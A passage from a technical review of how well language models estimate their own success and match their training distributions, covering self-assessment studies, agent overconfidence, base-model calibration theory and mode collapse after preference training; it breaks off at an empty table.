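They also asked selected models for 20 judgments each per question at a temperature of 1. The table compares the AUROC of a model's own judgments with that of the average judgment of all the models. The last column is for a simple classifier that counts features such as "maybe", "wait" and "stuck" in the question and the reasoning behind the model's judgment.

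| Subject | Model | Own judgments | All models' judgments | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Easier mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Harder mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
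| Programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The average of all the models' judgments predicted a model's results better than its own judgments did in six of the seven rows. But averaging reduces noise, so a group could outperform each member even if every member had some self-knowledge. A stronger test would measure whether adding a model's own judgment improves a prediction that already uses the group's. The pairwise comparison is closer to this, but its yes-or-no answers at a temperature of zero can't distinguish 55% confidence from 95%. Together with the small effects from Kadavath and colleagues and the probes, these results suggest that current models' stated self-assessments contain little, if any, private information.

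### When failure has a cost

A self-assessment matters most when a model can decline a task. Suppose success earns 1 and failure costs 2. If the chance of success is p, accepting the task earns an average of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

If the loss from failing a task is twice the gain from succeeding, the expected value of accepting it is positive only when the probability of success, p, is above two-thirds. More generally, with a gain G and a loss L, a task is worth accepting when p is above L / (G + L).

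Now suppose a model receives 100 tasks, with an 80% chance of getting each task right in half of them and a 40% chance in the other half. If it knows this, it accepts only the easier 50 and earns an average of 0.4 on each, or 20 in total. An overconfident model that puts its chances at 95% and 75% accepts everything. It earns the same 20 on the easier tasks but loses 40 on the harder ones, ending with −20. It would have done better to decline every task, even though it ranked them correctly. A user who knew about the bias could avoid the loss by accepting only tasks with a stated chance above 90%, but if the model stated the same chance for every task, no threshold could separate the easier tasks from the harder ones.

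Barkan and colleagues first asked models to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks. They turned reasoning off, because otherwise a model could have solved the task before giving its estimate. Most models were overconfident but still ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Only the Claude family became less overconfident as its models became more capable. The researchers then offered models contracts with equal gains and losses, so the threshold for accepting one was a success probability of one-half.

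In the contract experiment, each model received nine offers in a row and could see its earlier decisions and results. The prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose, but it got no better at predicting which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit was about zero. Every model still predicted success more than half the time at the ninth contract.

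Sonnet could become much more selective without much change in its estimates because it was risk averse. Barkan and colleagues inferred this from the estimated chance p_T at which each model switched from declining to accepting. If w is the money earned so far and u(w) is how much the model values it, a model at the threshold should be indifferent:

p_T × u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

The threshold p_T is 50% for a risk-neutral model and higher for a risk-averse one. Every model behaved as if it were risk-averse. A small fall in such a model's estimated chances of success can push many tasks below the threshold, so caution can partly compensate for overconfidence.

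However, the contracts do not test self-knowledge. For most of the models, the researchers chose from 271 tasks that all of them had solved and 193 that none had. A model could therefore make the maximum profit by recognizing tasks that were hard for all the models.

A model's choices can show how confident it is without it having to state a number. In the Delegate Game from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), a model can answer a question itself or hand it over. Most models' choices were related to their earlier uncertainty about the same question, measured by token probabilities or correctness, even after controlling for superficial features. This is some evidence that models can act on an internal confidence signal, although the effect was limited.

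### Estimates during long tasks

In a task that takes many steps, a model can revise its estimate of whether it will succeed as it works. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to fix software problems using up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and asked for a new estimate after each call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The reasoning models were no better at predicting their success than the other models.

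In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder programming tasks and had a separate copy of each model make the estimates. Before the work began, this copy could read the existing code but not run it. Afterwards, it could also examine the proposed solution.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
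|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

With a gain of 1 for a working solution and a loss of 2 for a faulty one, Gemini's average estimate implies an average gain of 0.31 per submission, but submitting everything would lose an average of 1.34. Seeing the solution didn't seem to help the models identify failures and may have made them worse at it. However, the differences are within the margin of error for 100 tasks.

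Estimates of the chance of success fell during the work. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, below its actual success rate. It fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so the later estimates were no more useful for deciding when to stop. Prompting the model to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in finished work. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, which subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate could also have done.

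Results were more encouraging on research tasks, but only for confidence at the final step. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models for their confidence at every step of long web searches and expert-level questions. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through, below 0.70 at 90% of the way, and 0.85 at the final step. The researchers therefore recommend using final confidence to decide whether to start again, rather than interrupting an agent midway.

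They attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. In one task, an agent looked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence was between 55% and 70% during the first four searches, which mostly followed approaches it then abandoned, and rose to 95% once it had found and checked Francis L. Bartels. Across the tasks, confidence was only weakly related to success before the last change of direction and more informative afterwards. But the later steps are also closer to the end, when the agent may have an answer to check, and this alone could explain the improvement. Having an answer to check may also be why final confidence worked better here than in programming, where a plausible solution can still fail tests that the model hasn't seen.

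If failed attempts run longer than successful ones, the step number alone can help predict failure, and a model can appear to foresee failure just by lowering its confidence as an attempt goes on. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) therefore separates three abilities: recognizing hard tasks, noticing how far an attempt has gone, and distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Testing the third ability requires comparing attempts at the same task and the same step.

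Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward based on the Brier score, which compared the model's stated confidence at each step with the outcome of the whole attempt. On simulated household tasks, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling which of its attempts at the same task would succeed. The improvement at the first step may not reflect self-knowledge, since other models might fail the same tasks.

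### Could a narrowed distribution explain the errors?

Some of the overconfidence in answer probabilities seems to come from sharpening. Kadavath and colleagues found that their post-trained models were badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three benchmarks, as one would expect if post-training had mainly sharpened the distribution over answers. A model's estimate of whether it will answer correctly is a separate statement with its own distribution, so changing the answer probabilities need not change that estimate.

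Sharpening the distribution over estimates could still make an existing bias worse. Suppose a model asked for its chance of success writes 90% in half of its replies, 50% in 30% of them and 20% in the other 20%. Its average estimate is 64%. Cubing the probability of each reply and rescaling so they sum to one raises the average to 80%, because the model now writes 90% in 78% of its replies. If the most common estimate had been low, sharpening would have reduced the average. Sharpening can therefore amplify optimism, but something else, such as grading that rewards guessing, has to create the preference for a high number.

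Sharpening the answers can also raise the success rate on questions the model usually gets right and lower it on those it usually gets wrong. If the model's self-assessments did not change, it would become overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. These errors would tend to cancel out on an even mix of the two, so they don't explain the consistent overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found.

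Hathidara's experiments show that a model's self-assessment can improve while its output distribution narrows. During training on recorded attempts, the average entropy of the model's tokens fell to about a sixth of its earlier value. Before training, low entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did. Afterwards, on a simulated shopping task, low entropy had an AUROC of 0.430, which is worse than chance, while the AUROC of stated confidence had risen from 0.462 to 0.850. But this training directly rewarded accurate estimates, so the experiments don't show whether narrowing harms self-assessment when training does nothing to preserve it.

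## How well do models match their data before post-training?

Base models have had no preference training or reinforcement learning, so neither can be the cause of their failures. Pre-training rewards accurate probabilities, and on short factual questions base models are usually about as confident as they are accurate. But pre-training rewards accuracy only on the next token of existing text, so base models can still make errors in long passages, on rare words, and on requests unlike anything in the training data.

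### What cross-entropy rewards

Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. If a word follows a context 70% of the time and the model gives it a probability p, the average loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is 0.61 at p = 70%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.76 at 90%. For a whole vocabulary, with p* for the proportions in the data and p̂ for the model's probabilities,

cross-entropy = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p̂)

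Training can lower the cross-entropy loss only by reducing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p* ln(p*/p̂), because the rest of the loss is the entropy H(p*), which depends only on the data. The divergence is zero when the model matches the data and positive otherwise.

When a model can't match its data exactly, log loss penalizes it less for spreading its probability too widely than for leaving something out. A model that gives no probability to a word that occurs has an infinite loss. If it instead puts 10% of its probability on words that never occur, and otherwise matches the data, its loss rises by only −ln 0.9, or about 0.11.

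Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, calculate how much wider the model's distribution will be. Changing the temperature slightly has the same effect as scaling the weights of the model's last layer, which training already adjusts. At the end of training, a small change in temperature should therefore no longer lower the loss. Averaged over the training text, this condition gives

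entropy of the model = cross-entropy = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p̂)

The model's entropy thus exceeds that of the data by the remaining KL divergence. For example, suppose "yes" follows one context 70% of the time and another, equally common context 90% of the time. A model that can't distinguish the contexts does best to assign "yes" a probability of 80% in both. Its entropy is 0.50 nats, while the data's entropy averages 0.47 across the two contexts, and the difference of 0.03 is the KL divergence. The model still has perfect confidence calibration, because it is right in 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident.

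Zucchet and Linderman tested the equation on OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of open models. At every size, the average entropy closely matched the loss on the data the model was last trained on. Larger models had lower loss and lower entropy. After supervised fine-tuning, the equation held on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pre-training data.

Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pre-trained models assign probability to text outside the data rather than being overconfident about likely tokens. The equation alone doesn't establish this, because a model can have too much entropy on average and still have too little in many contexts. In the example above, no probability went to a word missing from the data, and 80% was too high for one of the two contexts.

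### From tokens to meanings

Accurate next-token probabilities might also give a model accurate confidence in the meaning of a whole answer, though the connection isn't obvious. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for it. Their version of sampling-based confidence groups answers that have the same meaning and uses the probability of the most likely group as the model's confidence.

On questions where a model is 70% confident but only 60% accurate, multiplying the probability of every wording in the top group by 0.643 and rescaling lowers the model's confidence to 60%. The average loss on the choice of group falls from 0.696 to 0.673. The loss on the full text of the answer falls by the same amount, because the adjustment doesn't change the relative probabilities of wordings within each group. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove the converse, that a model has perfect confidence calibration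 if no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss at any level of confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pre-training finds these adjustments when they are easy to learn, reasoning that a well-trained model should already include any simple improvement. Earlier theory supports a weaker version of this assumption, but nobody has proved it for large language models.

An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can carry it out one token at a time. Let w be the multiplier for the top group, and let g be the chance that the answer will end up in that group once the model has written a particular next token. The adjusted probabilities are

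new probability ∝ old probability × [1 + (w − 1) × g]

Suppose the top group is "Paris" and w is 0.643. If the next token is "Paris", g becomes 1 and the factor is 0.643. If it is "Rome", g becomes 0 and the factor is 1. If it is "It's", the answer is still undecided, so g stays at 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. To apply the right factors, the model needs to represent g, its probability of answering "Paris", at every step, including before it writes anything. It doesn't need to represent whether "Paris" is correct.

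This leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated on questions they answer directly. They may lose this calibration when they reason step by step, because a model usually can't predict its answer to a mathematics problem before working through it. Preference training and reinforcement learning may also break calibration, because neither minimizes cross-entropy. Supervised fine-tuning does, so it should harm calibration less.

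### Calibration tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, one of which other researchers had chosen to be hard for OpenAI models. Five worked examples in each prompt showed the model whether to answer in a few words, in a full sentence or after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning.

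Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, even though they got far fewer questions right. A model can therefore be well calibrated without knowing much, as long as its answers vary enough to reflect its uncertainty when it doesn't know.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To separate the effects of the training methods, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B, a model from 2023. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one model family, and supervised fine-tuning and DPO used different data.

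Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common of a model's 50 answers was almost always right, but its share of the 50 was often much lower than its chance of being right. Slips in the reasoning could explain this, since they would lead to many different wrong answers while the right answers still agreed. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems but overconfident on harder ones, so post-training doesn't always make models overconfident.

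Testing the theory's condition doesn't require knowing any correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. Models were better calibrated in the answer styles where they learned to make this prediction more accurately. The experiment covered only one model family and one set of mathematics problems. The styles that are easy to predict are also the ones without reasoning, so a factor other than predictability could have produced some of the correlation.

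Pre-training lowers the average loss over all the training text, which doesn't guarantee calibration on any one set of questions. To be calibrated on each test, a model has to recognize the kind of question and adjust its confidence to match. The results suggest that base models do this for trivia and simple mathematics. They don't show that a base model would be calibrated on questions chosen because models fail them, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam.

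### Errors that build up over long texts

During pre-training, a model predicts the next token of text it did not write. When it generates text, its own tokens become the context, and one odd token can lead to more. Cao and colleagues measured the resulting rise in entropy in base models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of an encyclopedia article, a story or a program, along with the prompt for stories and the problem for programs, and then wrote up to 1,024 more. At first, entropy per token was close to the log loss on human text. Entropy then rose, while the loss stayed level or fell slightly.

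This is compatible with Zucchet and Linderman's equation, which holds for contexts taken from the training text. Cross-entropy does not directly train a model to continue its own mistakes. According to an earlier theoretical result that Cao and colleagues cite, if a model's KL divergence from the true distribution is ε, its entropy at step t can differ from its log loss by up to ε + √(εt). With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.11 at the first step and about 1 at the hundredth.

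Larger models might be expected to make fewer such errors. To estimate how quickly errors should decline, Cao and colleagues analyse a simplified model that goes off course whenever it writes a token it saw only once in training. They assume that the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, a pattern called a power law. With m training tokens, the chance of writing a token seen only once is then proportional to

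m^(1/α − 1)

If α is close to 1, as it is for ordinary text, this chance hardly falls as m grows, because more data always brings more rare words. For α = 1.5, the measured value for programs, the chance falls roughly as the inverse cube root of m.

Measurements on real models were similar. The gap between entropy and log loss shrank roughly in proportion to model size to the power −0.05 for text and −0.3 for programs. It shrank somewhat faster in the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with powers of about −0.13 for text and −0.35 for programs. If those newer trends continued, a model would have to be about 50 million times larger to reduce the gap to a tenth for text, and about 700 times larger for programs. Three datasets are too few to confirm that the power law explains the difference, and Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families improved partly because their developers finished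 pre-training on cleaner, less varied data.

Developers and users avoid incoherent text by lowering the temperature, excluding unlikely tokens or using an instruction-tuned model. These methods increase log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning affected entropy and log loss more in the larger Qwen2.5 models, but other model families didn't consistently show this pattern.

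The cost is not inevitable in theory. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could correct its entropy without raising its log loss if it could predict how unpredictable the rest of the text would become after each possible token. The adjusted probability is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + a) × e^(−a × F)

where F is the predicted entropy of everything that follows and training chooses a separate value of a for each position. Lowering the temperature penalizes every unlikely token. This rule penalizes a token more if it tends to lead to disorder, so a rare word that leads to a coherent passage can keep more of its probability. The proof assumes an accurate predictor for every token at every position, which makes the method impractical, but it shows that keeping a long text coherent doesn't have to reduce its variety.

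### Are base models less varied than their training data?

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, report an apparently opposite result. They gave OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo the first three to five tokens of short passages from each model's training data and had them write the next two to four. The models' continuations were less varied than the real ones.

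Each passage has only one real continuation, so the researchers couldn't calculate its entropy directly. Instead, they embedded the openings (X) and continuations (Y) and built a matrix of similarities between every pair of samples. The eigenvalues of such a matrix, once rescaled, sum to one like probabilities, so they have an entropy. The measure subtracts the entropy of the openings from the entropy of the openings and continuations together:

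variety = exp[H(X and Y) − H(X)]

The result is roughly the number of distinguishable continuations after allowing for differences among the openings. The table gives the values for 20,000 samples.

| Model | Training text | Ordinary sampling | Always choosing the likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 338.6 | 297.3 | 218.9 |
| Pythia | 262.6 | 241.8 | 176.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 260.0 | 238.5 | 179.4 |

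Always choosing the likeliest token is bound to reduce variety, so ordinary sampling is the more important comparison. It gave values 8% to 12% below those of the training text. The gap also appeared in larger models and in continuations of up to 64 tokens. With eight-token openings, the gap generally grew as the continuations got longer, though one might expect a rise in entropy to close it.

The two kinds of entropy measure different things, however. Zucchet and Linderman use the model's probabilities for each context, as do Cao and colleagues. Wu and Farnia have only one real continuation per opening, so they compare continuations across similar openings. Suppose 1,000 openings have nearly identical embeddings, and each leads to a different person's name in the training text. A model that hasn't learned the names might always choose from the same 50 common ones. After any one opening,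 the training text has one possible name and the model has 50, so the model's entropy is too high. Across all the openings, the training text contains 1,000 names and the model's output contains at most 50, so the output has too little variety. A model that hasn't learned rare details could therefore show both results.

The contexts also differ in length. In pre-training, a model predicts most tokens from hundreds or thousands of earlier ones, so it can match its data on average and still match it poorly after openings of three to five tokens. The gap shrank with longer openings. For 16-token continuations under ordinary sampling, OLMo's shortfall was 5.1% after eight tokens and 1.5% after 32, although a longer opening also leaves the continuation less room to vary. Cao and colleagues started from at least 128 tokens and followed the text for up to 1,024, so the two studies hardly overlap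 in the lengths they tested.

Sampling software could also have widened the gap, because some widely used programs exclude all but the most likely tokens by default, which would make a model look less varied than it is. A direct comparison would require calculating both measures on the same continuations, sampled from the full distribution. Until someone does this, Wu and Farnia's results are evidence that these base models cover only part of the range of their data, but not that pre-training sharpens their probabilities.

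### Acceptable tokens far down the ranking

Excess entropy would do little harm if every acceptable token ranked above every unacceptable one, because a cutoff could then remove only the unacceptable ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this property order calibration and tested whether models have it. At a given point in a reply, they tried many next tokens, let the model finish the reply from each by always choosing the most likely token, and asked another language model whether the result was acceptable. For every possible cutoff, they calculated precision (the share of kept tokens that were acceptable) and recall (the share of acceptable tokens that were kept).

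No cutoff kept both precision and recall high. In a story task with Qwen3.5-35B, precision dropped sharply near the top of the token ranking, while recall was still rising slowly tens of thousands of tokens further down. The trade-off got worse over three successive tokens. Larger models in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families did slightly better overall, but their recall at 80% precision stayed low and didn't rise steadily with size.

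Small losses at each token compound over a reply. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if many steps have this trade-off, any cutoff that keeps whole replies acceptable also excludes nearly all of the acceptable replies, and the share that remains shrinks exponentially with the number of such steps. If the cutoff removes 20% of the acceptable continuations at each step, about 11% of the acceptable replies remain after ten steps and about 1% after 20.

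Pre-training is likely to leave such errors in the ranking. Swapping two tokens that each have a probability of around one in a million changes the loss by about a millionth at most, so training does little to put them in the right order. The test probably overstates the practical damage, though, because precision counts every retained token equally. An unacceptable token that would appear once in a million replies lowers precision as much as one that would appear in every tenth reply.

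Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe a separate problem with shape calibration. Even if the acceptable tokens rank above all others, most of the probability may go to only a few of them. Suppose each token has a tenth of the probability of the one ranked above it, and the top two are acceptable. The model chooses an acceptable token 99% of the time, but its effective number of acceptable choices is only 1.36 out of 2. Over ten such steps, the effective number of replies is about 2% of the number of acceptable replies.

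Errors in how a model ranks tokens and errors in the shape of its probability distribution can occur separately. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked to name a random US state, a cutoff based on the number of acceptable tokens, but not on which tokens they were, recovered full variety without any invalid replies, so the ranking was correct and only the shape was wrong. The same kind of cutoff fell short on sequences of random digits.

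Evidence that base models have the shape problem is weaker. The clearest tests used instruction-tuned models, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open which stage of training causes the problem. The random-digit experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests that much of it appears after pre-training, since the Olmo 3 base model spread its probability fairly evenly over the ten digits and the post-trained version did not. Order errors are easy to explain from pre-training alone. They can reduce variety indirectly, because a user who excludes unlikely tokens to avoid nonsense also excludes acceptable ones.

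### Fine-tuning on a limited sample

A model can also miss its target proportions because it has seen too few examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* analyses this using the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same request are identical:

C(p) = Σ pᵢ²

R is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. It is 1 when the two match, above 1 when the model is too narrow, and below 1 when the model is too varied (over-dispersed).

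Suppose a model learns about a fair coin from two flips and copies the proportions it saw. Half the time it sees one head and one tail and learns 50/50. Otherwise both flips are the same, and it learns that the coin always lands that way. Across many such models, the average probability of heads is exactly right, but the average collision probability is 0.75 instead of 0.5, so R is 1.5. Random variation between samples therefore makes models too narrow on average, even though it favours neither heads nor tails.

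The starting point can have the opposite effect. Suppose the target gives four answers 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and a model that began with 25% for each has moved halfway toward it. Its collision probability is 0.32, compared with 0.52 for the target, so R is 0.61. The general formula for a particular context combines these effects:

average R = 1 + (V + B² + 2 p·b) / C(p)

Here V is the variance between models trained on different samples, b is their average distribution minus the target p, and B² is the sum of the squared entries of b. V and B² can't be negative, so they can only add to narrowness. The last term, 2 p·b, is negative when the average model gives too little probability to the target's common answers, and it can outweigh the other two.

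Experiments with artificial languages confirmed that models can be either more or less varied than their data. The researchers trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes so they could measure every term in the formula. Models that started from random weights were too varied when trained on the smallest samples but too narrow when trained on most of the larger ones. These models were trained with the same cross-entropy loss as in pre-training, so neither error required rewards or human preferences.

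*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also proves that the collision probabilities of model and target differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them, so perfect training would give exactly the right variety. The bound is loose when there are many acceptable answers. With 50 equally common answers and a KL divergence of 0.01, it still allows the model's effective number of answers (1/C, where C is the collision probability) to fall to about eight.

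The researchers tested the effect of more data on real models by fine-tuning four instruction-tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began closest to 1, but small amounts of fine-tuning made its answers less varied, and its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. On programming problems, two models started with too much variety and two with too little, and fine-tuning moved all four toward the variety of human solutions.

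These experiments show that supervised fine-tuning has no fixed tendency toward mode collapse. They don't show how varied the outputs of base models are, because all four models had already been post-trained. Matching the collision probability also doesn't guarantee the right proportions. If 70% of people say "yes", a model that outputs "no" 70% of the time still has a collision-probability ratio of exactly 1.

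A model that matches its data perfectly can still lack variety if the data do. Zucchet and Linderman found that fine-tuning lowered the entropy of OLMo 2, even though cross-entropy favours more entropy than the data have. They attribute the drop to the low entropy of the fine-tuning examples. If most fine-tuning examples answer requests for a city with the same city, a well-trained model will repeat that city, and collecting more of the same data won't fix this.

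### Failures that need no preference training

A model can have any of the four failures without preference training, but base models are more prone to some than to others. They are mostly not overconfident in short answers, at least when experimenters measure confidence by sampling. Sampling gives little evidence about the confidence a base model would state in words. Its training text contains numbers that people used to describe their own confidence, and the model minimizes its loss by reproducing those numbers, whether or not they match its own accuracy.

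Lack of variety can come from a sampling cutoff, a low temperature, or fine-tuning on too few examples or repetitive ones. Without these, a base model is more likely to give some nonsensical answers than to name one city almost every time, unless its training text does the same. It can still fail to match requested proportions, because that text probably contains few such requests.

Pre-training also gives a model little reason to assess its own abilities accurately. Calibration as Nakkiran and colleagues define it requires a model to be able to predict which answer it will give, but not whether it can complete a task. Kadavath and colleagues had to train their predictor of success on the model's own results. In ordinary text, statements about ability are mostly people describing what they themselves can do, and a model that reproduces those statements accurately may still be wrong about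 itself.

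## How could post-training produce several of the failures at once?

Base models are mostly well calibrated on short factual questions and rarely give the same answer every time, so overconfidence and repetition most likely arise in post-training. A common explanation is that rewards concentrate the model's probability on fewer answers, but other explanations fit some of the evidence on output diversity better.

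### Two early observations

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after reinforcement learning. For multiple-choice questions, it plotted the probability the model gave to an answer against how often that answer was right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the plots and points out that the pre-trained model was well calibrated. The model was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. The plots use the probabilities the model gave to answers, so they don't show how much confidence GPT-4 would have stated in words.

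The other observation, about variety, comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which a researcher writing as janus published at the AI company Conjecture in November 2022. The post reported that the output of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was much narrower than that of its base model. In the original title, janus attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but then learned that OpenAI had not trained the model that way, and corrected the title while keeping the observations. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* describes the actual method as similar and based on the same human feedback. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, identifies it as supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples. In that post's early experiments, text-davinci-002 collapsed more than models trained with reinforcement learning, some of which had more entropy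 than base models.

The correction shows that narrowing doesn't require reinforcement learning. But fine-tuning on selected samples can have the same effect as a reward. Suppose a model gives answers A and B equally often, and raters keep 70% of the A samples and 10% of the B samples. The kept samples are 87.5% A, and a model that learns to match them will give A at that rate.

### How a reward changes the probabilities

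Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let p be the starting model's distribution over answers, q the trained model's distribution, and R(y) the reward for answer y. The objective is

J(q) = Σ q(y) R(y) − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]. The distribution that maximizes it is

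q\*(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives R(y) = β ln[q\*(y)/p(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective cancels p and leaves

J(q) = β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ q\*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence in the second is zero when q equals q\* and positive otherwise, so only q\* maximizes the objective. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short version of this standard proof. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is designed to reach the same optimum.

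GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to explain the loss of variety. Z cancels when one compares two answers, a and b:

q\*(a) / q\*(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] × exp[(R(a) − R(b)) / β]

A small difference in reward can therefore become a large difference in probability. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. If β is 0.05, the answer with the higher reward becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, a split of about 88% to 12%. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.005 produces a split of 99.3% to 0.7%.

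If two answers earn the same reward, training leaves their ratio unchanged. Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer may earn 1 and every wrong one 0. Suppose a model uses one correct method in 50% of its attempts and another in 0.5%. At the optimum, wrong answers have nearly disappeared, but the first method is still 100 times as common as the second, whatever the value of β.

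The paper's mathematics therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in its title. The objective leads to collapse when reward differences are large compared with β, or when the starting model already strongly prefers one of several good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues themselves conclude that variety depends mainly on these quantities. The formula also describes an optimum that real training may not reach.

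### A preference for familiar text

Rewards would sharpen a model systematically if they favoured answers that were already likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings do this, because people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and, leaving aside a noise term, model the reward as

R(y) = r(y) + α ln p(y)

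Here r(y) is the true quality of the answer, p(y) is its probability under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. Since exp[(α/β) ln p(y)] equals p(y)^(α/β), the optimum becomes

q\*(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(r(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, the term for true quality is the same and cancels, leaving the base distribution raised to the power γ. Because γ is above 1 whenever α is positive, this sharpens the distribution in the same way as cubing the probabilities.

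To look for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and found that raters tended to judge the more probable response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5 Base.

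Equally correct responses can differ in quality. If the more probable response also tended to be clearer, raters who cared only about clarity would produce a positive α. The estimate also uses the average log probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. If the bias applies to the average, the power for answers of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, this is 6.7 for a one-token answer and 1.03 for a 200-token answer. The bias could then greatly sharpen a choice of city but hardly affect a choice between two whole stories.

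The timing of the diversity loss is also a problem for typicality bias as the main explanation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used embedding distance to measure how varied the poems were from successive versions of Tülu 3 70B. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after supervised fine-tuning 20.8% and the version after DPO 10.8%, so about 71% of the drop came before the model trained on any preference pairs. Preferences could have influenced the fine-tuning data, as they did for text-davinci-002, but the experiment doesn't test that.

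### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a prompting method of the same name, in which the user asks a model for several responses, typically five, with a probability for each. The argument for it is that a sharpened model gives the most likely reply to any prompt. Such a model should therefore answer a request for one coffee joke with a stereotyped joke, but a request for a distribution of coffee jokes with a varied list.

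In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompting did. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much as smaller ones. Ordinary prompts for a US state kept producing California and Texas. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out probabilities for all 50 states. Averaged over ten trials, these were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

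People also rated pairs of responses for dissimilarity on a scale from 1 to 4. The table shows their average ratings.

| Task | One response per request | A list of responses | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
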